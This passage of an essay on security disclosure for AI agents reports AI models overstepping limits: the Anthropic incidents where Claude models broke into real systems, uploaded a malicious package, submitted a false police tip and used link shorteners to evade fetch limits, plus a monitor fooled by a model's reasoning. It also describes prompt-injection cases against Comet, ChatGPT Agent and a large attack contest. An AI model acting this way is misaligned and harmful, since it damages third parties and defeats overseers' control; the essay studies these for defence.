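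A hint helps attackers by shortening their search. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them. *BountyBench* found a similar difference between exploiting a flaw from a full report and finding one unaided. A rumour contains less information than a description, so the success rate with a rumour should fall somewhere between those with and without a description. Newer models need less help, so attackers may find some flaws during an embargo without any rumour.

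Madhavapeddy's own test is a demonstration, not a measurement. He is an expert on the software and knew the flaw was real, and path traversal is one of the easiest kinds of flaw to recognise and exploit. Someone who hears a false rumour, or a true one about complicated code, could search for a long time.

Statistics on how quickly attackers work also need caution. In an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits, quoted by Mayoral-Vilches, the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days for 2018 to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. But if the analysis groups flaws by the year of disclosure, the later figures must be short, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 hasn't yet had 771 days in which to be exploited. Limited observation time also shortens the recorded lifetimes of flaws in young projects. Attackers have probably become faster, though not by as much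 as these medians suggest.

Madhavapeddy considers long embargoes with many participants dangerous. His main recommendation, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), is that projects release fixes much faster. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog says he also proposed developing in private, releasing continuously and "virtual patching", in which a filter in front of a server blocks an attack until the real fix arrives. Developing in private would give up some of the openness that is supposed to expose flaws. The curl project has responded to the same pressure differently, by moving minor flaws into public view and bringing forward a release for a severe one.

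### PHP2Shell as a test

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 that went unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, the security company Calif used AI to turn them into working exploits that could take over a server. PHP's maintainers had in effect made a triage decision that no longer held once better tools were available.

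The security company Wiz also used AI to find exploitable flaws in PHP. According to a timeline reproduced in Willison (2026), Wiz discovered the first flaw on 19 August and reported its findings on 24 August. PHP acknowledged the reports on 21 September and planned to release the fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report. That was well within a 90-day deadline, but almost half of those 58 days passed before PHP acknowledged the reports.

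On 20 October, a day before the release, details of the two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, leaked along with demonstration code. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), which draws on the company's network of protected servers, reports that CrowdSec blocked its first PHP2Shell request at 10:37 UTC on 21 October. The CVE entries appeared at 13:34, and PHP released the fixed versions at 14:00. By then CrowdSec had blocked requests from 18 internet addresses.

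Other companies saw earlier activity. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports a suspicious request to one of the company's honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, about 16 hours before the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. If that is correct, somebody knew about the flaws three days before the leak. But decoys like OffSeq's cannot confirm that an attack would have worked. The first requests OffSeq recorded against the easier of the two flaws came more than two hours after the fix.

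Many more people then tried to exploit the flaw. Constantin (2026) wrote on 22 October in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. CrowdSec saw requests from 1,187 addresses in five days, half of which sent only one, although the known attacks need several. On 26 October it still knew of no publicly confirmed break-in, because none of the public exploits worked reliably on PHP's standard settings.

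This counts against a strong version of Madhavapeddy's claim. Attackers had demonstration code and then the fix itself, which is much more than a rumour, yet most of them failed. Exploiting PHP2Shell requires precisely corrupting a program's memory, whereas an attacker could exploit Cohttp with one line of text. A July flaw in the website software WordPress went very differently. According to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild*, attackers began probing the company's decoys the morning after the fix came out. Within 48 hours they had moved on to mass attempts to copy databases and create administrator accounts.

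Later findings on PHP2Shell support Madhavapeddy more. The security company Dream reported an attack, observed on 25 October, that took complete control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the attacker, whom Dream suspects of links to China, found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed these to 240 that ran a suitable version of PHP, and attacked them automatically with a custom exploit. Claude Code was present on the attacker's machines, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggests that AI helped to write them.

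A capable attacker had a working exploit within five days of the leak, while many others using public code were still failing. Slow updates also helped the attacker. The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, an old series that did not get an official fixed release on 21 October, and the attacker gained full control through a Linux flaw that had been public since May.

Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, adds that the company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations by 29 October. At the end of that month, Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. The rush to update may have helped, as may the difficulty of the exploit. In November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a related flaw that remained after the repair and gave attackers another way to the same result.

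The difference between Cohttp and PHP matters for agents because most flaws found in agent frameworks are simple ones, such as missing permission checks, path traversal and shell command injection. Attackers can exploit these without carefully manipulating memory. An agent project should therefore expect attackers to act on a hint or a public fix about as quickly as they did with WordPress.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

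The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act now makes some of these steps legal duties for companies that supply software and connected devices on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, as Mayoral-Vilches explains. Manufacturers will then have to repair flaws without delay, run a process for coordinated disclosure and publish information about the flaws they have fixed.

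For now, the Act requires a report only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. The flaw that exposed OpenClaw's gateway password would not have counted, because nobody had evidence of an attack. This test is stricter than the American practice. CISA added PHP2Shell to its catalogue on 26 October, but it counts attempts as active exploitation, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). Millions of failed attempts would probably not have started the Act's reporting period. Dream's report would have started it for the maker of the firewalls, if that company sells them in the EU.

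Under the Act, open-source developers' duties depend on their role. Volunteers who contribute code or publish it without any commercial activity have none. An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use counts as an "open-source software steward". A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development, but the authorities cannot fine it. The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward. A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product would be a manufacturer with the full set of duties.

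Manufacturers will also have to tell maintainers about flaws they find in open-source components and share any fixes they have written. Projects could then receive more finished fixes, but also more reports. The duty to disclose flaws once they are fixed may matter just as much for closed agents. If companies comply, they will find it harder to fix flaws silently, and comparisons between their advisories and those of open projects will be fairer.

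Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI has already undermined the Act. He thinks "active exploitation" will no longer be a useful signal once automated attacks never stop. PHP2Shell suggests otherwise so far, since investigators could still distinguish a few dozen known break-ins from millions of attempts. His stronger objection is that a product can pass its assessment and, without any change to it, become easy to attack a week later because an AI has found an old flaw. He recommends continuous defence by AI agents, which his employer, Alias Robotics, develops.

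The Act's most useful provision for the last stage, the wait for users to update, may be that products should install security updates automatically by default where appropriate. That would move many users into the top row of the update model. But the duty falls on manufacturers, so it won't help someone who installed a free agent framework on their own computer and forgot about it.

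## Flaws in an agent's behaviour that its source code does not show

An agent can do harm even when its code works as the programmers intended. If it receives an email with instructions to forward its owner's passwords and the model follows them, there may be no faulty line of code for a reader to find and no fixed version for users to install.

Few advisories describe such flaws. Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, only 11 (2.3%) concerned the text the model reads. These flaws may be rare, people may seldom report them, or maintainers may not count them as vulnerabilities.

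### When prompt injection counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists the kinds of report that maintainers close without action, including "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass." A planted instruction that the model follows therefore counts as a vulnerability only if it also gets the agent past a permission check, a login or a container.

One advisory describes an injection that did qualify. OpenClaw's model can change some of the gateway's settings, and a handwritten list was meant to block it from changing the sensitive ones. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, the software gained new settings that the list didn't cover. An attacker who had fooled the model could then permanently change how the agent ran commands or passed on login details. The incomplete list was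 an ordinary code flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues sort flaws by the component that performs the unsafe operation, so they may classify cases like this under the gateway or the tools. More than 11 of the advisories may therefore involve injection.

Under this rule, fewer prompt injections count as vulnerabilities when the user has less protection. OpenClaw's permissive default settings, for example, leave no command policy to bypass, so an email that makes the agent delete its owner's files wouldn't count.

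The maintainers' reason for the rule is that they can't repair Claude or GPT. Their advice is to "assume the model can be manipulated; design so manipulation has limited blast radius." On its security programme page, OpenClaw lists prompt injection first among the risks of agents, promises that "Nothing is out of scope", and plans to detect injection attempts and require approval for sensitive actions. But this work doesn't produce an advisory each time somebody fools the model.

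Google's bounty programme for AI products, announced in October 2025, also excludes prompt injections, alignment problems and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* adds that Google still encourages people to report them. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered injections that secretly change a victim's account or property, but excluded jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session. Those rules would cover the email that deletes someone's files.

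*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider sample of 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. The model played a part in the attack in only 205 (7%). Many of the components were file formats, web servers and other software that may never interact with a model, so the share for agents is probably higher. In Shen and colleagues' sample of agent applications, 37% of the flaws depended on the model or other parts specific to agents. Both samples come from public records, so they depend on what each project considered worth recording.

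### Finding a flaw by running the agent

A model can respond differently to the same request, so one harmless run is weak evidence that the agent is safe. The reviewer formula also applies with runs in place of readers and *p* as the share of runs in which the behaviour appears.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a real value for *p*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, so a single run would have had a 79% chance of missing this behaviour.

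| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 43 runs | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 runs | 10% | 230 |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 0.1% | About 23,000 |

Anyone who can run the agent can easily repeat a test, but repetition doesn't help if the test never creates the conditions that trigger the behaviour. Before its models attacked real systems, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Its checks before release did not reveal the risk of such attacks. The many-eyes argument applies best to behaviour in the choice of test conditions, because outsiders can think of ones that a company's staff overlooked.

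Source code can suggest what to test. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt. Someone reading the code can see from this that prompt injection is possible, but not how often it will work.

In *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*, Lusk tested the LlamaIndex framework by planting a document that told the agent which tool to use. When LlamaIndex passed the agent the raw text of the documents it found, explicit instructions in the planted document made the agent choose the wrong tool 50% to 83% of the time. When another component summarised the text first, the planted document had no measurable effect. The source code shows what each component does, but Lusk had to run tests to discover that summarising worked as a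 defence. Lusk used one local model, so the percentages may not hold for others.

Lusk described the weakness in a blog post rather than reporting it as a vulnerability, because LlamaIndex's policy "explicitly scopes prompt injection out", which he considered reasonable. Anyone who relies on advisories to choose a safe configuration would have missed it.

Users also notice when an agent misbehaves, but they often see only part of what it did. Someone who talks to an agent through a messaging app may get the final reply without the commands that led to it. Pirch and colleagues explain that how much the user sees depends on the app and the agent's settings. The full record can also contain private data, so users have good reason not to attach it to a public bug report.

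### A contest with 194,331 attacks

Contests give many people a reason to look for behavioural flaws and a safe place to do it. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 947 people were recruited to play an online game and attack ten imitation agents. The security company Lakera ran the study with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two universities.

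The researchers froze each imitation agent at one moment of its work. The model received all the text it would see at that point, and the player controlled part of that text. This setup isolates the model's behaviour from flaws in the surrounding software. In one example, a coding assistant reads a file of project rules, and an attacker who can edit the file tries to make the assistant add a malicious package to its code.

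The game randomly assigned each player one of seven models and scored every attack from 0 to 100. A score above 75 unlocked the next of four difficulty levels. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, about 205 each, and 10,935 of them (5.6%) succeeded.

The researchers tried the successful attacks on all seven models, selected the 210 that worked best overall, and used them to test 34 models, with 3,150 runs per model. A model's vulnerability score is the average success of the attacks on it, from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score. Most models were harder to fool when they could reason before answering. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones from the same family.

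Given these results, the rarity of such flaws is a poor explanation for OpenClaw having only 11 advisories. Fewer than a thousand volunteers found thousands of ways to manipulate the imitation agents. Those agents weren't OpenClaw, but people use several of the same models in real agents. The policy of closing injection-only reports probably explains more of the low count.

The quality of the attacks mattered a great deal. The 210 selected attacks had an average score of 0.56 across the models, compared with 0.18 for the other attacks the researchers prepared for publication. A benchmark built from ordinary attempts would have made every model look much safer. Relying on fifty code reviewers who can't recognise a difficult flaw would likewise make software look safer than it is.

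Bazinska and colleagues withheld the best attacks and planned to give the affected companies a chance to respond before releasing the weaker ones. Publishing the best attacks would have helped other researchers, but it would also have helped attackers and let companies train their models to pass the test.

### Open and closed weights

The models at the top of that ranking had closed weights. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34. That was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without reasoning, so the scores of open and closed models overlapped.

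Bazinska and colleagues caution that they tested the open-weight models alone, whereas companies usually add filters and other safeguards to closed models. The gap between the two groups could therefore come from the safeguards instead of the models. Someone who builds an agent on a company's service benefits from those safeguards either way, but the result doesn't show that publishing a model's weights makes it easier to manipulate.

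The choice of attacks may have put the closed models at a disadvantage, because at least six of the seven models in the game were closed and the researchers kept the attacks that did best across all seven. Closed models still did better, though some of them were newer than the models on which players had developed their attacks.

None of this measures how quickly people find behavioural flaws. Open weights should help people find them faster, because testers don't need an account that the company could suspend. They can also remove the safeguards and test the model without them, which the public can't do with Claude. Attackers can do all of this too. If the developer trains a safer version, nobody can recall the old copies, whereas a company can replace a closed model on its own servers for everyone at once.

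Repair is difficult in both cases. Ma and colleagues had AI agents try to fix 101 of the vulnerabilities in which a model played a part. The best overall success rate among ten combinations of repair tool and model was 53%. For prompt injection it was 29%, whereas such tools have reached up to 72% on conventional vulnerabilities. More than 70% of the failures were fixes that missed some attacks or broke the software's normal functions. People have understood prompt injection for years and still have no complete fix, although Raymond expected that once somebody understood a problem, the fix would be obvious to someone.

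### Malicious skills

Skills fall somewhere between code and behaviour, because a skill is mainly a text file of instructions for the model, though it can include programs. In February 2026, the malware-checking service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills, according to Pirch and colleagues. Only 28 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories up to mid-April concerned the distribution of plug-ins and skills. A malicious skill is usually an outsider's attack rather than a mistake in OpenClaw, so the marketplace can delete it without an advisory or a new release.

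Public review should work better for flaws in skills than for most behavioural flaws, because anyone can open a skill and read what it tells the agent to do. Review is still difficult, because marketplaces now offer more than a million skills and a skill's text doesn't determine what the agent will do. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model chooses its tools as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions with another model, task or conversation. A reader may catch an instruction to download a suspicious program but miss one that becomes dangerous only in combination with the user's email.

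Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious OpenClaw skill that delivered malware in two stages through instructions to the model. OpenClaw gives an installed skill the same trust as its owner's instructions. The attack did not pass through the part of OpenClaw that checks commands, so fixing every bypass in that check would not have stopped it.

The project's security programme covers the marketplace and includes planned integrity checks for skills. These checks can confirm that nobody has altered a skill since its author published it, but not that the author was honest. Deleting a skill from the marketplace also doesn't necessarily remove it from computers that already have it.

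### Incidents in private logs

The most detailed evidence about harmful behaviour comes from companies' own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of its models' runs, and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems.

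That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for review by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. At a minute each, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read them. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

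Anthropic had records of the incidents, but its interpretation of them changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Six weeks later, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as not real. Anthropic published that transcript so that other researchers could check its analysis.

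Outsiders had seen some of the effects. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the Python package collection, and 15 systems installed it. Anyone could have found the package, and the affected organisations could have noticed the intrusion, but they would have had trouble recognising Claude as the source.

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July is an even clearer case. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a site about unsolved murders. It claimed in the tip that it might have seen someone matching a description, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions but did not forbid the model to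 submit forms.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their own records, marked as spam. They put the delay in detecting and reporting it at two months and called the delay "unacceptable". Although the police already had the tip, only Anthropic could tell that a model had written it.

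Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, also reports that Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, which readers can't check, and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

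Public code would have revealed the configuration mistake that left the tests online and the gap in the instructions about forms, but little else. To find the rest, outsiders would have had to run the models under similar conditions. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. At those rates, a few runs would be enough to reveal the behaviour. But the test models lacked the safeguards of the public versions, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. The UK AI Security Institute could see such behaviour because it had access that ordinary researchers lack.

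### Where to report a behavioural flaw

An outsider who finds a behavioural flaw may have nowhere to report it. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports that involve only prompt injection, and the model's developer may exclude prompt injection from its bug bounty. Neither controls what a skill's author writes.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem for general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They found that the channels and norms for reporting AI flaws were far less developed than those for software security. Companies' terms of service can forbid the testing that would reveal a flaw, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, but a report to one company may never reach the others.

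Their proposal has three parts. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules, which would make flaws easier to reproduce and triage. Companies would accept reports on a much wider range of problems than security holes and promise legal protection to people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone whose system might be affected, which matters especially for agents because the best attacks in the contest worked on several models.

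Some of what Longpre and colleagues proposed now exists, though not necessarily because of their proposal. OpenClaw promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. It also asks for a standard set of details, including steps to reproduce the flaw and advice on how to fix it, and gives low priority to reports without them. These requirements are easier to meet for a missing permission check than for a behaviour that appears in one run out of a hundred and that nobody knows how to fix. Bazinska and colleagues had to contact the affected model companies themselves, a job that Longpre and colleagues wanted shared infrastructure to do.

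AI companies have also begun to publish more of what they find. OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune, and Anthropic is setting up a regular process with criteria for what it will report and when. Both companies still choose what outsiders see. METR has more access under its agreement with Anthropic. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and an extension needs Anthropic's consent.

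## Choosing how openly to release an agent

How a developer releases an agent affects how much outsiders can learn about it and what they can do about its flaws. Most agents fit one of four arrangements.

| | Hosted service | Closed program on users' machines | Open framework, closed model | Open framework, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT Agent | Claude Code | OpenClaw with Claude | OpenClaw with Nemotron |
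| Who can inspect it | The operator. Outsiders can only test it | The developer. Outsiders can also take the program apart | Anyone can read the code, but only the model's owner has the weights | Anyone |
| Who can fix it | The operator | The developer | Anyone can repair the code in their own copy, but only the owner can retrain the model | Anyone, though retraining takes skill and computing power |
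| Who can update users | The operator, all at once | The developer, if users allow automatic updates | Users update the code, and the owner updates the model | Users |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Partly | The model, but not the code | No |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent can use a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access and outside services such as Google Drive. Because it runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can withdraw it from everyone at once.

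A closed program can be hard to withdraw. Anthropic could stop supplying Claude to old copies of Claude Code, but those copies could keep working with another model. Researchers have already run Claude Code on GLM-5.3, a model with open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the important boundary at the publication of a model's weights, because the developer then loses whatever control it had over how people use the model.

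Withdrawing an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that restoring an earlier version of an agent's code doesn't reverse the agent's actions either. If the agent has emailed a password to a stranger, the stranger still has it. Back doors planted through skills have also remained after the skills were deleted.

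Few agent developers have to decide whether to publish weights. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Most developers are therefore choosing among the first three columns. Outsiders can learn little about safety from what developers disclose. The index's researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations.

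### Cheaper checking by outsiders

Catalini, Hui and Wu, the economists who warned about using AI to check AI, also defend openness. They argue that keeping weights secret does little to stop determined criminals, who can already get around the restrictions on closed models. In their view, publishing weights mainly makes independent security research cheaper. Outsiders can test a company's safety claims and share the tools they build. People also use an open model in many more settings, which exposes problems the developer would not have seen.

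Their model adds the developer's own capacity for oversight to the public's, after multiplying the public's by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with openness. If nobody outside is looking at the software, the public's share is zero and openness adds no oversight, as with Mailman.

Catalini and colleagues accept that openness could make the worst outcomes more extreme even as it lowers the average harm. They call the net effect an empirical question but expect it to be positive, because most users act in good faith. Their expectation may be less reassuring for an agent with shell access, because a user can lose everything on the machine in one bad outcome.

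Steinberger makes a more practical case in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website. He writes that "being open is why we got safer quickly". He says that OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Reports labelled critical were the least reliable, with only 14 of the 109 published and the other 95 closed.

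This is about 12 reports a day, 41% of them valid, compared with 15% for curl. Steinberger says that reports have since dropped significantly, which he attributes to the hardening of the software. He also describes help that a closed project would probably not have received, including full-time maintainers from Tencent and engineering time from Nvidia.

OpenClaw fixed hundreds of flaws through open development, but nobody knows how a closed version would have fared. OpenClaw's fame attracted the reports and the corporate help, and most open projects get neither. Steinberger also has a stake in how open development is judged, because he founded the project and works for OpenAI, which sponsors it.

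### Copies that nobody can recall

The scheduling software company Cal.com took the opposite view in April 2026 and closed its production code after five years as an open-source company. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet argues that anyone can now point an AI at public code and scan it systematically for flaws. He compares publishing the code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Cal.com still publishes a separate version for hobbyists.

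Secrecy probably helps Cal.com more than it would help the maker of an agent that people install, because Cal.com's production code runs on its own servers and attackers have no program to take apart. In *MobileCybench*, AI agents that had the program succeeded almost as often without its source code as with it. But Anthropic found Pumfleet's main example, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, while looking for flaws to fix, so the same scan can help defenders as well as attackers.

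Cal.com also couldn't make its old code secret again. Pumfleet says the company has rewritten core systems such as authentication, but attackers can still study old copies of any code it left unchanged.

The same problem is more serious for model weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and then people with no special skill can use the unsafe version. An outdated agent framework mostly endangers the person running it, but a model without safeguards can also help its user harm other people.

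In *Position*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) support open-source AI but warn that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Testing and monitoring need steady funding, which volunteers can't reliably provide. They want public institutions to pay for that work. They also note that running the best closed models through an open framework costs several times as much as a subscription to the model company's own program. That price could mean fewer people use an open framework and notice its flaws.

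### Counting only the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes making this disagreement more precise by asking about a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, the paper found too little research to answer the question.

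Their method has six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). They designed it for models, but it also works for an agent's source code:

1. Specify the threat. Here, an attacker finds a missing check and reaches users' shells.
2. Assess the risk that exists anyway. Without the source, the attacker could still test the program or take it apart.
3. Assess existing defences, such as sandboxes and permission prompts.
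4. Look for evidence of added risk. The best available is the small difference in *MobileCybench*.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. For code flaws, this mostly means releasing and installing fixes quickly.
6. State the uncertainty. It is large here, because that experiment tested Android apps instead of agents.

This evidence suggests that publishing an agent's code adds a small risk. If enough outsiders take an interest in the code, the benefit of their flaw reports could easily outweigh that risk.

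The main reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that small risks accumulate, a point the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes about open-weight models. If each of 20 releases raises the total risk by 5%, the total ends up about 2.7 times as high, even though each developer could truthfully claim to have added very little. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also propose testing what a skilled attacker could make a model do after modifying it, and repeating the tests whenever its training or tools change significantly.

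The size of the added risk remains disputed, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make this more likely.

### Between open and closed

A developer can give selected outsiders access before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model to around 40 organisations instead of the public because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI released one version widely with strong safeguards and gave vetted defenders a second version with fewer restrictions.

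On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Z.ai then published the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes.

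The two-week delay gave maintainers little time to fix flaws. Z.ai's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and even curl's experienced team needed 29 days to release its most urgent recent fix. The added safeguards may not last either, since Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, explain that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. A delay as long as maintainers need to release fixes would have protected more people.

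Bounties pay outsiders to look for security flaws. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI has one that covers agents and their connections to outside tools. OpenClaw had no bounty and "no budget for paid reports", according to its February 2026 security policy, yet it received more than a thousand reports within a few months. A famous project can evidently attract reports without paying for them, but an unknown one may need a bounty to get any, and curl's experience suggests that the bounty will also attract junk reports.

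A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes a legal version, in which the company agrees not to sue, and a technical version, in which it agrees not to suspend researchers' accounts. The technical version matters most for a hosted agent, because outsiders can't test it without an account. Researchers can run an open framework on their own machines without anyone's permission, but the company that supplies the model could still suspend their access to it.

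### Two agents tested before launch

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, 16 outside researchers with biosafety expertise made 110 attempts to break its safeguards. According to VentureBeat, 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, and OpenAI made fixes before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse from May. It had access that ordinary users don't get, including to the private reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Over the summer it supplied more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities.

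The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access, which it used to learn how the system worked. It later tested the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI at first thought other protections would keep attackers from using them. CAISI then combined them with planted instructions that took over the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

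OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and users had nothing to install. Early access therefore helped even though it didn't expose these flaws before the launch. OpenAI didn't have to publish its code to give CAISI and the UK institute this access. But this account comes from OpenAI, which chose the testers and decided what to publish.

Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet, a browser with an AI assistant, before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four ways the testers found in April 2025 to plant instructions in a web page. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant would send the user's private emails to the attacker. One attack worked only because the testers had made spelling mistakes. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant detected the attack.

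Perplexity's head of security said the company closed these gaps before launch. But ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reports that hidden instructions could still manipulate the public version, for example to display phishing links. Although ActiveFence had a commercial interest in the finding, the finding is plausible. If correcting a few misspelled words can change whether an attack works, no audit can try every variation.

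### A small team with a new agent

Suppose three programmers have written an agent that runs shell commands on its users' computers. They rent the model from a large company, so they only have to decide whether to publish the framework's code. They can't take the code back once it is published, so they have a reason to begin with a small group of invited users and publish when they are ready to handle reports from strangers. This recommendation is a judgement, because nobody has compared agents released in stages with agents released all at once.

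The team first needs a private way for people to report flaws. GitHub provides one, so it takes little work to set up. The team should also promise not to take action against good-faith testers, and ask for steps to reproduce each flaw. The attacks on PHP and WordPress are fairly good evidence that early disclosure can help attackers, but nobody has measured how many attacks a private channel prevents.

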